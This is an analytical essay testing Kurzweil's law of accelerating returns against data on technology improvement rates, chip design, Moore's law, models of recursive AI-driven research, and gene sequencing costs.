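In the appendix, Kurzweil also considers stronger feedback and shows that if dW/dt = W^a, W reaches infinity at a finite date whenever a is above 1. He rejects such equations because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far match a double exponential. But the limit on matter and energy would eventually stop a double exponential too, and when Nagy and colleagues tested six series in 2011, they could not distinguish a double exponential from a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

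In place of a power law, Kurzweil proposes a network effect. He argues that a network of n users has a value proportional to n log n, and by analogy writes

dW/dt = W + W ln W

The appendix incorrectly gives the solution as W = exp(e^t). Substituting u = ln W turns the equation into du/dt = 1 + u, so u = Ce^t − 1 and the correct solution is W = exp(Ce^t − 1). The printed formula solves dW/dt = W ln W instead. Both solutions are double exponentials, so the error doesn't affect Kurzweil's conclusion. The analogy is a more serious weakness, because he gives no reason why the growth of knowledge should follow the value that users get from a network.

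### Where the Singularity comes in

In the 2001 essay and the later book, Kurzweil derives his Singularity from the thousand enhanced scientists, not from the equations he adopts, none of which reaches infinity at a finite date. The scientists could make themselves more intelligent still "because their intelligence is no longer of fixed capacity". Once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. He writes "This, then, is the Singularity" only at this point. In the 2004 version, he similarly expects acceleration to continue "when the technology itself takes full control of its own progression".

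This is the narrow claim, widened to include enhanced people. Cheaper computing alone would not bring it about. Kurzweil accepted that a computer with the processing power of a brain would not automatically have a brain's abilities. He expected the missing software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods.

Kurzweil uses the law mainly to predict when computing power equal to the brain's will become cheap. The 2005 appendix estimates the brain's power at 10^16 calculations per second, which $1,000 would buy around 2023 and one cent around 2037. By 2049, $1,000 would buy the computing power of ten billion brains.

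Kurzweil says that errors in the brain estimate hardly affect his dates, but this is true only if the acceleration continues. He estimates that simulating every connection between neurons in detail would require 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times the lower estimate. On his curve, $1,000 would buy this by about 2031, only eight years after it would buy the lower amount. With a constant doubling time of two years, the same error would delay the date by 20 years.

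According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on Kurzweil's forecasts, he has repeatedly said that AI will do everything a human being can by 2029 and that the Singularity will come by 2045. The essay also describes him as treating the law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. The law's equations cannot prove this, because they do not include the step from cheap computing to self-improving minds.

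### The forecast for 2023

Kurzweil's date for brain-equivalent hardware has passed, so his prediction can now be checked. The result depends heavily on what counts as a calculation. Arithmetic on 32-bit numbers needs far more circuitry than arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and Kurzweil does not specify a precision. He did say in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Neural networks tolerate low precision, so the 8-bit figure is probably the fairest comparison.

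Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card that people also use to run AI models, in October 2022 for $1,599, or about $1,050 in 2005 money. The following comparison with the forecast uses Nvidia's peak speeds for the card, excluding any gain from skipping zeros.

| Precision | Peak operations per second | Shortfall against 10^16 | Year when Kurzweil's curve reaches this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
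| 32-bit floating point | 8.3 × 10^13 | 120 times | 2016 |
| 8-bit floating point | 6.6 × 10^14 | 15 times | 2019 |
| 4-bit integer | 1.3 × 10^15 | 8 times | 2020 |

At 8 bits, the hardware was therefore more than three years behind the curve, and at 32 bits, about six. These figures understate the lag, because programs rarely reach peak speed and the price excludes the rest of the computer. Even so, the forecast was decent for one made two decades earlier.

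The predicted acceleration has held up less well. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil said that computation per dollar had risen a billionfold since he was a student and would do so again in the next 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months. At that rate, the RTX 5090, released 27 months after the 4090, should have offered more than six times as much computing per dollar. At $1,999, it offered almost exactly the same amount per dollar at 32-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision. Two consumer products are too few to establish a trend, and data-centre chips may have improved more, but products like these should show some sign of shrinking doubling times.

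### Whether information technologies are a class apart

If feedback through information makes technologies accelerate, information technologies should improve differently from others. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, avoided circular reasoning in testing this by classifying technologies before measuring their progress. They grouped technologies by whether they handle information or energy, and by whether they store, transport or transform it. They then measured progress using records that mostly go back more than a century.

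Information technologies generally improved by 19 to 37 percent a year and energy technologies by 3 to 13 percent. Computing speed, for example, rose by 37 percent a year, while the power that engines and motors deliver per kilogram rose by 5 percent. There were exceptions, such as the energy that capacitors store per litre, which rose by 21.5 percent a year, about as fast as the amount of information that storage devices hold in a given volume. Both groups improved exponentially, and neither showed strong signs of levelling off.

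Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared 62 technologies, including chemicals, hardware, energy sources and beer, using data series of 10 to 39 years. For each past date, they forecast later costs using only the data available by then, and scored the errors. They concluded that information technologies are "not special in terms of the functional form" of their improvement. Beer production and offshore gas pipelines also follow a Moore-type law, but they improve more slowly.

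Christopher Magee later extended his comparison to 28 fields. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) found a good exponential fit between performance and time in all 28. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) published the improvement rates for those fields and two more. The table converts some of these rates into doubling times. R² measures how closely the data follow an exponential, where 1 is a perfect fit.

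| Technology | Measure of performance | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | Bandwidth × distance per dollar | 1.1 years | 0.93 |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | Resolution per second per dollar | 1.5 years | 0.88 |
| LED lighting | Light per lamp | 1.9 years | 0.97 |
| Electronic computation | Calculations per second | 2.1 years | 0.90 |
| Capacitors | Energy per kilogram | 4.7 years | 0.97 |
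| Electrical telecommunication | Data rate per dollar | 4.8 years | 0.90 |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 7.3 years | 0.94 |
| Wind turbines | Watts per dollar | 7.5 years | 0.93 |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 9.9 years | 0.95 |
| Hybrid corn | Yield per acre | 58 years | 0.80 |

Information technologies dominate the top of the ranking, but their rates of improvement overlap with those of other technologies. LED lamps improved faster than computers, and data transmission over electrical cables improved no faster than energy storage in capacitors. Some of the series also have few data points, such as the one for magnetic resonance imaging, which has six.

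A much larger comparison, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) by Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee, used patents instead of direct measurements to estimate rates for 1,757 technologies. According to a summary of an early version by ITIF (2020), an American think tank, the 20 fastest-improving technologies all involved software, and more than 60 percent of technologies improved by less than 12.5 percent a year. Individual estimates of this kind deserve caution, because when Triulzi and Magee applied a patent-based method to electronic computation, it gave a rate three times the measured one.

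Handling information does not guarantee fast growth either. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, 2011) estimates the total capacity of the world's devices from 1986 to 2007. Computing capacity grew by 58 percent a year, two-way telecommunication by 28 percent and storage by 23 percent, but broadcasting grew by only 6 percent. These totals rise when people buy more devices as well as when the devices improve, so their growth rates are not directly comparable with the other rates.

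Faster-than-exponential growth is not unique to information either. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) describes such a trend in small arms, from bows to rifles, over about eight centuries. The trend holds for a composite measure of performance that the study constructs from the data, but not for projectile energy alone, so it depends partly on the choice of measure.

### Why some technologies improve faster

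Kurzweil would attribute information technology's lead to feedback, since computers help to design computers. However, Koh and Magee found that information technologies improved faster in every period for which they had data, including the decades before electronic computers existed. Feedback may have contributed to the later acceleration, but it does not explain the earlier lead, because telegraph cables did not help to design better ones.

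Chips may also have become cheap so quickly because factories made so many of them. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its makers double the total number they have produced. When Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law on their 62 technologies, it forecast costs slightly better than a plain exponential trend. But the two make nearly the same predictions when production grows roughly exponentially, as it had in almost every case. Telling them apart would require technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and the database had too few of those.

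Other measures of effort give mixed results. Magee and colleagues compared performance with the number of patents in 28 fields and found a good relationship in fewer than half. Performance grew exponentially even in fields where patenting had not. This counts against the idea that progress is proportional to effort, though the number of patents is a crude measure of effort. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found a stronger relationship using the quality of patents. Fields improved faster when later inventors cited their patents often and soon (a correlation of 0.76). That could mean that important inventions drive progress, or that inventors pay closer attention to fields that are already improving quickly.

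Koh and Magee favour an explanation based on design. Engineers can divide an information system into modules and improve each one separately, because the signals carry so little power that the modules hardly disturb each other. The parts of an engine pass large amounts of energy to each other, with heat and losses at every step, so changing one part forces changes to others. Claude Shannon proved that a message can arrive without loss of information, whereas every engine must waste some energy.

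In *Role of design complexity in technology improvement*, James McNerney, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues (2011) show how strong this effect could be. They model a technology as a set of components, each of which interacts with some of the others. At every step, an inventor randomly changes one cluster of linked components and keeps the change only if the cluster becomes cheaper. The larger the cluster, the less likely a random change is to lower its cost. In the simplest case, ten times as many attempts cut costs by 90 percent if the components are independent, but only by 54 percent if each cluster contains three components.

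This seems the best explanation for the long-standing gap, since it applies equally to the telegraph and the microchip. Koh and Magee do not claim to have excluded other explanations, such as differences in demand. If they are right, information technologies are special in how easily people can improve them, which is different from the technologies improving themselves.

### Medicine, solar power and the reach of the law

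In 2001 Kurzweil claimed that the law covers "all of technology" and can be measured especially precisely in information technologies. Since then he and others have tended to bring further fields under the law by reclassifying them as information technologies. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a popular book's claim that nearly every part of medicine is now an information technology "and therefore on an exponential trajectory". It also quotes *The Second Machine Age*, which attributes the lack of exponential progress in batteries to their being chemical devices, not digital ones.

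A technology does not have to be digital to improve exponentially. Batteries do, and in Triulzi and Magee's data they follow an exponential more closely than computers do, though more slowly, with performance doubling about every ten years.

Kurzweil has argued that nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, is turning solar energy into an information technology, so that it will grow exponentially like the rest. Solar panels have become much cheaper, but in data ending around 2010, their watts per dollar doubled every 7.3 years, almost the same rate as for wind turbines, which hardly anyone calls an information technology. Classifying solar power as an information technology therefore did not improve the forecast over that period.

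Kurzweil applied the law to nanotechnology through miniaturization. He estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, and on that basis expected robots the size of blood cells to be scanning brains from the inside by about 2030. The trend concerns how small engineers can make things. The size of a transistor gives little guidance on whether they can build such a robot and have it navigate through capillaries.

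The law is still testable in principle, since Koh and Magee's comparison was a fair test. It becomes untestable only if fields are classified as information technologies based on their growth.

### S-curves, complexity and milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that natural growth follows S-curves and that an exponential is only the early part of one. He thought the pace of change was already near its peak and would slow. Kurzweil replies that growth continues through a cascade of methods, with a new one taking over as each levels off.

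This reply has some historical support. Koh and Magee describe how progress in alternating-current power lines levelled off while high-voltage direct current continued to improve. But a successor does not always arrive quickly. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) counted 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, many lasting decades, in eleven series of performance data. These were identified by eye, without statistical analysis. Still, a 20-year plateau would make Kurzweil's dates wrong even if growth resumed afterwards.

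*Life Before Earth* (2013), a paper on the growth of biological complexity, objects that nobody can predict a singularity from the trend in computer speed alone. Kurzweil had said in 2001 that the Singularity would result from many interacting technologies, not just computing, but he based his dates for brain-equivalent machines on a single curve for computing.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that science runs into a "complexity brake": the more deeply researchers understand a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge each further step requires. They argued that faster computers would not remove this obstacle, because software with human-level intelligence depends on understanding the brain. The complexity brake is the fishing-out effect from the growth models, applied to neuroscience.

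Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, since it has to fit into the genome. He had made the same argument in the 2001 essay, where he put the genome at about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, and the brain's initial design at around 100 million bytes. The genome's size limits the length of the instructions, but even a short program can behave in ways that take years to understand. The most capable AI systems came from training large neural networks on text and other data, without a detailed map of the brain. Allen and Greaves's brake may therefore be real but apply to an approach that AI developers did not need to take.

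Kurzweil's most famous chart, which is also his most ridiculed, plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with the intervals between them shrinking along a straight line towards the present. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on long-term technological forecasting, describes how he extends the curve from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to the Singularity in the mid-2040s. The biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil had picked the events arbitrarily. Kurzweil had already responded to this objection in his 2005 book by plotting 15 lists of milestones from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which gave much the same line.

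Independent lists rule out rigging by Kurzweil, but not a bias that all the list-makers share toward the recent past, which people know and care more about. If someone names one milestone from ten thousand years ago, one from a thousand, one from a hundred and one from ten, the intervals shrink tenfold each time, and on the chart they form a straight line that points to the present. Someone who made a list the same way in the year 1000 would have drawn the same line, pointing to the year 1000.

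### What changed in 2024

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predicted dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He stated the law more modestly than in 2001, arguing that technologies giving people greater mastery over information create feedback loops that speed up innovation. This version is close to the broad claim about information technology, and it no longer depends on a theory of all evolution.

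The book also uses a lower estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10^14 operations per second instead of 10^16. By that estimate, the 2022 graphics card nearly matches a brain at 32-bit precision and exceeds it more than sixfold at 8-bit precision, so the forecast for 2023 is correct. According to the 2005 curve, however, $1,000 should have bought 10^14 calculations per second by about 2016.

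## Computer chips designed with computers

Engineers design every new processor with software that runs on older processors, and they couldn't design a modern one without it. Few technologies contribute so directly to making their own successors, so chips are a good place to look for the acceleration that the broad claim predicts.

### What software took over from designers

Intel's 4004, the first microprocessor sold commercially, came out in 1971 with 2,300 transistors, which a small team had laid out by hand. Designers then worked out the logic on paper and sometimes wired up a prototype from separate components to test it. They drew each layer of the chip at hundreds of times its final size, cut the shapes out of red film with knives, and checked them by eye. Technicians then shrank the pattern photographically.

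Programs took over these tasks during the next two decades. SPICE, a simulator that the University of California, Berkeley released in 1973, calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit, so designers can find mistakes before they pay for a chip. Placement and routing programs position the components and find paths for the wires between them. Logic synthesis programs, which spread in the late 1980s, start from a written description of what a circuit should do, such as add two numbers and store the result. They work out which logic gates to use and how to connect them. Other programs check that the layout matches the description and meets the factory's rules, such as the minimum distance between wires.

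Kurzweil told Edge that designers now choose some high-level parameters and computers work out "twelve levels of intermediate design". The number of levels depends on how one counts, but computers clearly help a great deal. The chip in Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card has 76.3 billion transistors, and a designer who placed one every second, day and night, would need about 2,400 years to place them all.

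People still decide what a chip is for, divide it into its main parts, write the description, and trade speed against power and cost, although AI systems have begun to do some of this too. Design software also can't do most of the factory's work. To fit twice as many transistors into a square millimetre, manufacturers need new materials, new machines, and months of trial runs before enough of the chips work. Computers help here, for example by calculating how to distort a pattern so that it prints correctly despite the blurring of light at such small scales. But layout software, the most visible part of the loop, mostly lets engineers use the transistors that a factory can already make. It therefore contributes only indirectly to the shrinking of transistors, the trend people usually cite as evidence for the loop.

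### Where Moore's law stands

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades. Progress slowed around the time design software was spreading, and it never returned to a doubling every year. It did not accelerate, though it might have slowed more without the software.

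Between the 4004 and the RTX 4090's chip of 2022, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 2.0 years. Part of this growth came from making chips bigger, from 12 square millimetres to about 609. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.6 years.

The number of transistors per unit of area has risen much more slowly since 2020. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025. (These names are marketing labels, not measurements.) For a typical mix of circuits, TSMC advertises about 15 percent more transistors per unit of area than in its 3-nanometre generation, which had about 30 percent more than the 2020 generation. Together, these gains amount to about 50 percent in more than five years, whereas doubling every two years would have produced about a sixfold increase.

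Manufacturers partly compensate by using more silicon. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell data-centre chip has 2.6 times as many transistors as its 2022 predecessor, mostly because Nvidia joined two large pieces of silicon, each with only 30 percent more transistors than the older chip. The RTX 5090 has about the same transistor density as the 4090, which helps explain why it offered no more computing per dollar.

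Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stopped following the trend much earlier. It doubled every 2.7 years from 1971 to 2004, when Intel's fastest processor reached 3.8 gigahertz. Until then, smaller transistors had needed less voltage, so manufacturers could pack them more tightly and run them faster without overheating the chip. Voltages then stopped falling as fast as transistors shrank. The fastest desktop processors of the mid-2020s run at about 6 gigahertz, whereas doubling every 2.7 years would have taken them past 600 by 2024. Additional transistors now mostly let a chip do more things at once.

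Cost per transistor fell with every generation until about 2012, and most industry estimates show it levelling off since then. TSMC does not publish its prices, but press reports suggest that a 2-nanometre wafer, the silicon disc that the company cuts into chips, costs from 10 to more than 50 percent more than a 3-nanometre one. The newer wafer fits only 15 percent more transistors in the same area, so each transistor would cost slightly less at best. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) also finds the price of computing consistent with a slowdown in Moore's law.

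### The effort behind the steady doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that keeping up the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues collected data on the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world. They divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree to estimate how many such people the money could have hired. They assumed constant progress of 35 percent a year, the continuously compounded equivalent of doubling every two years. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If 18 times the effort in 2014 produced the same growth as in 1971, productivity had fallen by a factor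 of 18, or about 6.8 percent a year, a rate that halves it every ten years.

The size of the fall depends on which research spending is counted. Intel, for example, branched out, and semiconductors fell from 75 percent of its patents in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the semiconductor share of its patents, they found a fall by a factor of 8. A broader count of spending gave a factor of 26. Counting Intel alone gave a factor of 347, but Intel is a poor guide to the industry because it accounted for only 0.4 percent of semiconductor research spending in 1971.

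Bloom and colleagues took care to include forgotten firms such as Fairchild, because undercounting research in the early years would exaggerate the fall in research productivity. Discoveries borrowed from other fields would bias the result the other way, by making chip researchers look more productive than they are.

The main objection is to the measure's baseline, which counts research as equally productive only if the same number of people keep achieving the same percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an earlier draft, objects that exponential models are easy to write down but should not always be the default. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. Measured by how many transistors each researcher added to a chip per year, productivity rose about 165,000-fold. The OECD, an organisation of mostly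 rich countries, likewise notes that many people don't adopt the percentage-growth framing. It adds that the number of "researchers" is not a headcount, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials.

The objection is a fair criticism of the paper's title, since it is misleading to say that ideas got harder to find if each one is worth thousands of times as many transistors as before. But it doesn't change the conclusions about the loop, which depend only on the growth rates of chips and of effort in the data.

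### How strong the loop in chips is

Research effort rose 18-fold over 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the last. If twice as many researchers achieve twice as much, the fishing-out exponent β in Jones's model is 0.19, close to his estimate of 0.2. The growth exponent for a fixed number of researchers is then about 0.8.

The same model implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, there would have been about ten doublings by 2014 instead of 21.5, and a doubling would by then have taken nearly eight years. Chips therefore support the broad claim for absolute gains but not for percentage growth, because people had to keep adding researchers to hold the percentage rate steady.

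This estimate already includes the help that computers gave. Bloom and colleagues count a computer as the number of researchers its price would have hired, however powerful it is. If cheap design software makes an engineer a hundred times as productive, the gain counts as higher research productivity, not as more research effort. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold even though researchers' tools kept improving. Without those tools, keeping up the doubling would have taken even more people.

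The data cannot show how much more. Bloom and colleagues point out that companies treated Moore's law as a target, as does Yudkowsky (2013) in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep chips improving at the expected rate while the difficulty of improving them varied. If so, better design tools might have led companies to hire fewer people instead of making chips improve faster. The rate of improvement would then look steady even if the loop became stronger or weaker.

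Chip sales paid for some of the extra researchers, and this weaker feedback loop can continue only as long as sales and the supply of engineers keep growing.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

An old thought experiment asks what would happen if chips supplied the researchers as well as the tools. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines able to do the work of computer scientists. Computing costs were then halving about every four years. He reasoned that once artificial computer scientists matched the human ones in number, the workforce would be twice as large and costs would halve every two years. He expressed this in two equations:

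dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, relative to the human community alone. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and A is a constant. Spending adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper, and more researchers speed up the fall in the price of computing. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date. If machines equal to the whole human community cost $100 million, and their owners spend $10 million a year, c reaches infinity in about 11 years. With ten times the spending, it takes less than five.

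Solomonoff said that the infinity only marked the point where the equations stop being valid, and claimed just a hundredfold growth in those 11 years. He recognised that his model required costs to keep falling. This had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor, and he admitted having "only a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered.

The better-known version leaves out the money. In Ord's account, which he credits to Solomonoff, computing speed first doubles in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and all the doublings together take four years. Yudkowsky starts with a doubling time of 18 months and reaches infinity after 36 months. He doesn't believe the number, but he takes it as an important hint that research should go much faster if researchers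 can use their results to speed up their own thinking.

Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law continued on the same trend past the point where machines had a billion times the computing power of a brain. Kurzweil suggested that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them. Yudkowsky replied that it would be a strange coincidence if the difficulty shot up just as machines took over the research.

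Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows how such a takeover might look from outside. He lets W stand for knowledge and V for computer speed, and assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers contribute in proportion to their speed as well, then

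dW/dt = 1 + V

and V becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose that speed doubles every two years while people do nearly all the work. Twenty years before the infinity, computers do about a thousandth of the research, and growth is only 0.1 percent above its old rate. Four years before, they do a quarter of it. Two years before, they do half. As in Kendiukhov's model, a long exponential trend would not rule out a runaway. But Moravec's model lets computers replace people completely, and fifty years of design software have instead left people with the tasks that it could not do.

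Moravec conceded that his assumption about knowledge was "surely too optimistic", because new ideas often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them. He found that the infinity still occurs under much weaker assumptions, including speed growing only with the square of knowledge. Moravec (2003) arrived at the familiar threshold, an exponent above 1, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*.

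### Testing the argument against the research figures

The four-year schedule assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Yudkowsky's version starts from human researchers working at a constant speed, but the number of researchers was not constant. The table shows how the schedule changes if each doubling takes more research than the last, using estimates of research effort by Bloom and colleagues. It still assumes that twice the research capacity gets twice as much done.

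| Rise in research effort, 1971 to 2014 | Extra research for each doubling | Time to infinity if the first doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original assumption) | 0 percent | 4.0 years |
| 8-fold (narrow count) | 10 percent | 4.5 years |
| 18-fold (main estimate) | 14 percent | 4.7 years |
| 347-fold (Intel alone) | 31 percent | 5.8 years |

The rising difficulty of chip research is enough to stop growth from accelerating when humans do the research, but when the research runs on the chips themselves, it delays the runaway by only eight months on the main estimate. Each doubling of the chips doubles research capacity but adds only 14 percent to the work needed for the next doubling. The growth exponent rises from about 0.8 with a fixed human workforce to about 1.8, entirely because the research now runs on the chips. This requires software that can do a chip researcher's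 job, which cheaper transistors do not provide by themselves.

Chips improved by 35 percent a year while effort grew by 6.8 percent, a ratio of about 5. Growth can run away if the ratio exceeds 1. *GATE* (2025), a later model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses a similar ratio of 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. The 5.2 figure comes from Tom Davidson's analysis of graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. The two estimates are probably this close partly by luck, since they cover different chips and periods.

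*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same comparison of growth rates for AI research, but counts computing as a separate input to research effort and weights each input by its share of spending. Doing the same for chips would lower the ratio, because the computing available to chip designers has grown far faster than the number of designers. If, for example, a tenth of research spending had gone on computing that grew 42 percent a year, total effort would have grown by about 10 percent a year and the ratio would be about 3.4, still well above 1.

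Duplicated work matters more. Since clock speeds stopped rising, better chips have mainly made it possible to run more researchers at once, rather than faster ones. Yudkowsky notes that Intel has not hired twice as many people and brought out new chips twice as fast, presumably because many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. *GATE* starts with λ, the exponent for duplicated work, at 0.4, so doubling the number of researchers gets only 32 percent more done. With that value and a ratio of 5.2, the schedule still reaches infinity, but in about ten years instead of four.

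### Waiting for the factory

The schedule also assumes that new chips exist as soon as someone has designed them. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Companies in Taiwan build faster, often in around two years. Once a plant is running, a wafer typically takes about three months to pass through it. The four-year schedule leaves one year for the second doubling, which is too short to build a plant, and six and a half weeks for the fifth, which is less time than it takes to make a chip in an existing plant.

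Companies can start building before the research is finished, and they can re-equip an old plant or use existing machines to print a better design. These shortcuts shorten the delay but don't remove it. Better designs for the same machines eventually bring smaller and smaller gains, and new machines can take decades to develop. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest details on today's chips, took more than thirty years to go from the first experiments to mass production in 2019.

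Faster thinking would have shortened some of that time. Yudkowsky offers a rough way to tell whether thinking or equipment limits a field. Most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their researchers' thinking is the limit, whereas astronomers schedule every minute of telescope time. By this test, equipment limits chip manufacturing as it does astronomy, because the machines are so expensive that chip plants run them day and night.

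Suppose that AI nevertheless cut the whole cycle, from design to working chips in large numbers, to as little as six months, and that each cycle still brought one doubling. If difficulty rose as on the main estimate, the first three doublings would take about 3.8 years and each later one six months. Chips would double about 15 times in ten years instead of five. Once the cycle reached six months, the pace would be four times the old one, but growth would again be exponential and would not become infinite in a finite time.

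Yudkowsky was seventeen when he first asked what would happen when computers did the research. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role in a runaway, because chip factories take so long to pay back an investment. He expected an AI to improve its algorithms and spread to existing computers instead, neither of which requires a new factory.

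## Gene sequencing and drug discovery

Gene sequencers turn the order of the four chemical letters in DNA into data, and Kurzweil counts sequencing among the information technologies. For several years it improved far faster than chips, although sequencers contribute little to the design of better sequencers. Chips do help engineers design better chips, yet their percentage growth has not sped up. Sequencing is therefore a good test of whether fast progress is a sign of self-improvement. It also shows whether an information technology speeds up the field that uses it, in this case the search for new drugs.

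### The price of reading a genome

Since 2001 the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has collected cost reports from the sequencing centres it funds. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* gives the series up to May 2022. (The copy in DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* ends at $525 instead of $562.)

| Period | Cost per human genome | Time to halve |
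|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 4.0 years |
| April to October 2015 | $4,211 to $1,245 | 3.4 months |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 to $562 | 5.7 years |

Over the whole series, the cost of sequencing fell about 170,000-fold, whereas halving every two years would have cut it about 1,300-fold. The lead over chips comes entirely from the four years after October 2007. Taken together, the other years saw costs fall more slowly than by half every two years.

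Until 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, which reads each fragment of DNA separately in its own thin tube, 500 to 600 letters at a time. The machines that replaced it spread enormous numbers of fragments over a glass surface called a flow cell. Colour-coded tags attach to the letters, a laser lights them up, and a camera records the colours. Each cycle reads one letter from every fragment at once, so the cost per letter falls as more fragments fit on the glass. The reads are only 75 to 150 letters long, and a computer works out where each belongs by comparing it with an already assembled genome.

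The institute's figures are estimates for a standard genome, not the actual costs of sequencing particular genomes. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that they are calculated by multiplying the average cost of reading a million letters by the length of the genome and by the number of times a machine must read each letter. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost of reading a single letter fell about 4,600-fold. The cost of a genome fell a fifth as much, because Sanger sequencing needed six readings of each letter and the short-read machines need thirty.

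Much of the equipment came from other industries, which had developed lasers, cameras and computers for their own customers. Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023) describes how Ultima Genomics, a newer manufacturer, replaced the flow cell with a silicon wafer and used machine learning to turn the images into letters. Ultima Genomics (2026) is also working with Nvidia to speed up the analysis with graphics chips. The drop in 2015 came from the HiSeq X Ten, a system from the manufacturer Illumina that ran many instruments in parallel and needed hardly any new chemistry.

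The later flattening may partly reflect a lack of competition. Illumina's machines soon did most of the centres' work, and the price of laboratory supplies depends on what rivals charge as well as on the technology. When Ultima announced a $100 genome in 2022, Illumina quickly brought out a machine that could sequence one for $200.

### List price and full cost in 2026

In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a price of $60 for reading a genome thirty times over, down from $80 in February 2025 (Ultima Genomics, 2025). The price fell from $100 to $60 in about four years, which amounts to halving every five or six years. That is close to the slow pace at the end of the NHGRI series.

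The $60 figure is the manufacturer's claim, and Ultima does not specify what it covers. In February, Ultima Genomics (2026) priced its single-wafer machine at $850,000 and gave its capacity as 30,000 genomes a year. Spread over three years at full capacity, the machine adds about $9 to the cost of each genome. A hospital that sequenced only 1,000 genomes a year over the same period would pay about $283 per genome for the machine alone. But *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* found that consumables, especially flow cells, were the main expense and did not get much cheaper per patient as volume rose.

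NHGRI's figures leave out quality control, the development of new technology and most of the analysis. For a medical test, the omitted work matters more than the sequencing. McElwee, Sansom and colleagues (2026), in *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, reviewed detailed costings that included bioinformatics and clinical interpretation, and found totals of £2,114 to £4,423 per genome in 2024 pounds. Some of those costings used older machines, so the total today is probably lower. Human Longevity (2026) sells a clinical-grade genome to consumers for $599.

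A cheap genome is also incomplete. The machine's short reads show how a person differs from a reference genome, but can miss stretches where the two differ too much. A Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *科學家重建首個活人完整基因組* (2026), quotes a leader of the first complete reconstruction of a living person's genome, which assembled the chromosomes from each parent separately. He puts the cost of such a genome at about $5,000.

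### What sequences contribute to sequencers

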